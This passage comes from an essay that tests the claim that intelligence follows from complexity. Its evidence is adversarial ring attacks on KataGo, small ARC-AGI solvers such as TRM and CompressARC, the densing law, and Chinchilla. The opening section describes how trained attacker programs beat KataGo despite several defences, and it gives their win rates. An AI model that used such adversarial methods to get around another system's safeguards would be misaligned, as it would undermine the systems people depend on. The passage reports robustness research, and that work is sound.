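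In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including ring positions in its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The search figures in the table are the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 positions.

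| Program under attack | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
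| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version won only 4% of games when that version searched 4,096 positions. But in every case the team found some attack that worked, usually with a small fraction of the computing that went into the defender.

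A rating system can't represent these results, because professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo looks superhuman against some opponents and helpless against others, so anyone who rates players by their results needs to say which opponents count. Defenders of task performance can answer that a better test would report the worst result next to the average. That seems right, and it is roughly what Tseng and colleagues propose. But it makes superhuman skill much harder to establish, because testers can never be sure they have found the opponent a player does worst against.

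The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because the attacker could practise for as long as it needed against an opponent that never learned from a loss. Nobody can play millions of games against Lee Sedol while keeping him from learning, so nobody knows what weaknesses such an attacker would find in his play. The ring attack itself doesn't work on people, though, and they don't need to be experts to see it coming.

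The brain's greater complexity may not explain why people are safe from the attack. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily be told how to defend. The missing knowledge is therefore about a sentence long, a few hundred bits at most, and storing it doesn't take hundreds of terabytes of wiring. A defender of premise 4 can reply that the novice understands the sentence only because of everything else he knows, including what a ring is. That is fair, but it changes the claim. The brain would then be better because it can take in a new idea and apply it broadly, which is closer to learning efficiency than to complexity.

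The nine rounds of training support this reading. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, but the next attacker usually beat it again with a slightly different ring. To a person, these rings differ only subtly and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned each variant more or less separately.

### Seven million parameters against 671 billion

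In 2025 several very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles that Chollet designed to measure learning efficiency. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 40.3% of the puzzles with 27 million parameters, and that its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), solved 44.6% with no more than 7 million. TRM was smaller because it used one network instead of two.

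TRM makes up for its size by running the same network many times. It keeps the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, and repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times in a row, and then y ← f(y, z),

where f is the network. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, says that TRM goes through up to 16 such rounds of improvement and that it also solved 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is the trade between length and running time that Legg and Levin described, with a short program that runs for longer.

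*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that gets no training before it is given a puzzle. It then trains on that puzzle alone, with the solution removed, to find the shortest description of everything in it. A description that uses the right rule should be shorter than one that lists the grids cell by cell, and the same rule should also fill in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* puts its running time at about 20 minutes a puzzle on one graphics processor.

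For comparison, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the paper that introduced TRM, lists the scores of several large language models, including DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Parameters | What it trained on | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20% |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC-style puzzles and altered copies of them | 45% |
| HRM | 27 million | ARC-style puzzles and altered copies of them | 40% |
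| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | A large part of the world's text | 16% |

DeepSeek R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as TRM but solved about a third as many puzzles. If the score measures intelligence, premise 4 fails badly here. Defenders of the premise will say that the score doesn't measure intelligence, because DeepSeek R1 can also translate, write programs and explain the rules of chess, while TRM can only fill in grids. They have a point, similar to the one about Deep Blue, because the larger system can do more kinds of task and a single test doesn't reveal that.

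The small networks are an awkward case for learning efficiency too, because ARC-AGI was meant to resist such specialised systems. TRM was trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would later be tested on, in many rotated and recoloured versions. It also learned a separate label for each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero with a blank or wrong label, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. Chollet's formula would count this training as experience and lower TRM's rating, but a leaderboard that shows only the percentage of puzzles solved leaves it out.

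CompressARC's results are harder to attribute to experience or built-in knowledge. It learns from a single puzzle, which is about as little experience as a learner can have, and its designers supplied only the network's structure and the goal of finding a short description. Of the systems in this section, it comes closest to what Chollet wants to reward. It also fits Dowe and Hájek's proposal that intelligence requires compression. However, it fails on four out of five puzzles and cannot do anything outside ARC-style grids.

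The small networks led general-purpose models only briefly. A network of 7 million parameters beat the large models of early 2025, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was solving nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So far, no similarly small network has come near that score.

### How fast the required size falls

A single test might favour small networks by accident, but the "densing law", which Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes a similar trend among general language models on several benchmarks.

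They began by training a family of small reference models with a single method, and fitted two curves to the results. One predicts how a model's error falls as its size and its training data grow, and the other converts that error into a benchmark score. For any other model, the curves then give the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same score. The model's density is

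density = parameters a reference model would need / parameters it actually has.

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of open models and found that the highest so far had doubled about every three months.

At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to a sixteenth within a year, so a model with 4.4 billion parameters would match one with 70 billion from the year before. John Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which means the larger model can store at most about 32 GB of information and the smaller about 2 GB. If these benchmarks measure intelligence fairly, we can't infer much about a program's intelligence from its size without also knowing when the program was made.

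The estimate has weak points. The reference models were much smaller than many of the models they were used to judge, so the curves had to be extrapolated a long way. Developers may also have trained later models on material that resembles the benchmarks, which would raise the density without making the models better at anything else. And small models often learn from text generated by a larger model, which was necessary but isn't included in their parameter counts.

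A defender of complexity can add that two models with the same score may differ in their range of knowledge. A model with 2 GB of capacity can store far fewer facts than one with 32 GB, and a benchmark that mostly tests reasoning would not show the difference.

### Complexity, data or computing?

The reply about the brain addressed programs that could play one game. Current language models have much broader abilities than Deep Blue and are also much larger, and the brain is larger still, which seems to support premise 4. But the models' parameters, training data and computing all increased together, so comparing an old model with a new one doesn't show which of these produced the breadth.

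In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated size from data in a well-known experiment. They trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as the company's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on tasks across many subjects, so a smaller network can be more capable on more than just grid puzzles.

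Defenders of premise 4 could still argue that Chinchilla was the more complex model. The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on a network's complexity, so a smaller network trained on more text may contain more information than a larger one with unused capacity. Settling this would require measuring the information in the weights, not just counting the weights. Estimates of epiplexity are a step toward that measurement, but they are still too rough to settle the question.

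The effect of computing is easier to isolate, because a developer can change the amount of computing while the weights stay the same. TRM's repeated rounds are one example. A related example is GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which differ because of a harness that must be tiny compared with the weights. A very small change in total complexity can therefore produce a large difference in performance. Defenders of the brain could reply that the weights must already contain the ability, and that more time or a better memory only lets the model use it.

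A more direct test of where breadth comes from would be to find the smallest network that can do each of ten kinds of task to a fixed standard, then the smallest single network that can do all ten. If each task needs 10 MB alone and the ten together need about 100 MB, the combined network is effectively a big switch, and each new ability needs new bits. If all ten fit into 20 MB, most of the machinery is shared. Minsky's view implies the first result, while a simple general algorithm would produce something like the second. Compression methods such as pruning would make the experiment practical for small networks, though they can only give upper bounds on the smallest size.

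A related experiment would compress one broad model step by step and record what it loses. It might lose facts about minor historical figures first and the ability to learn a new game from its rules only much later. That would suggest that most of the model's bits store knowledge and a much smaller part is used for learning. If the model lost the ability to learn early, the case for comparing intelligence by complexity would be considerably stronger.

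New tasks provide a different kind of evidence. A model that is broad because it has stored many separate solutions should do badly on problems unlike anything in its training, however many familiar ones it can solve. KataGo plays only Go, but its trouble with slightly different rings looks like this kind of failure. The evidence for general-purpose models is mixed, as it was for Opus 5 on the private Witness games. People outside the companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can rarely be certain that a task is new to a model.
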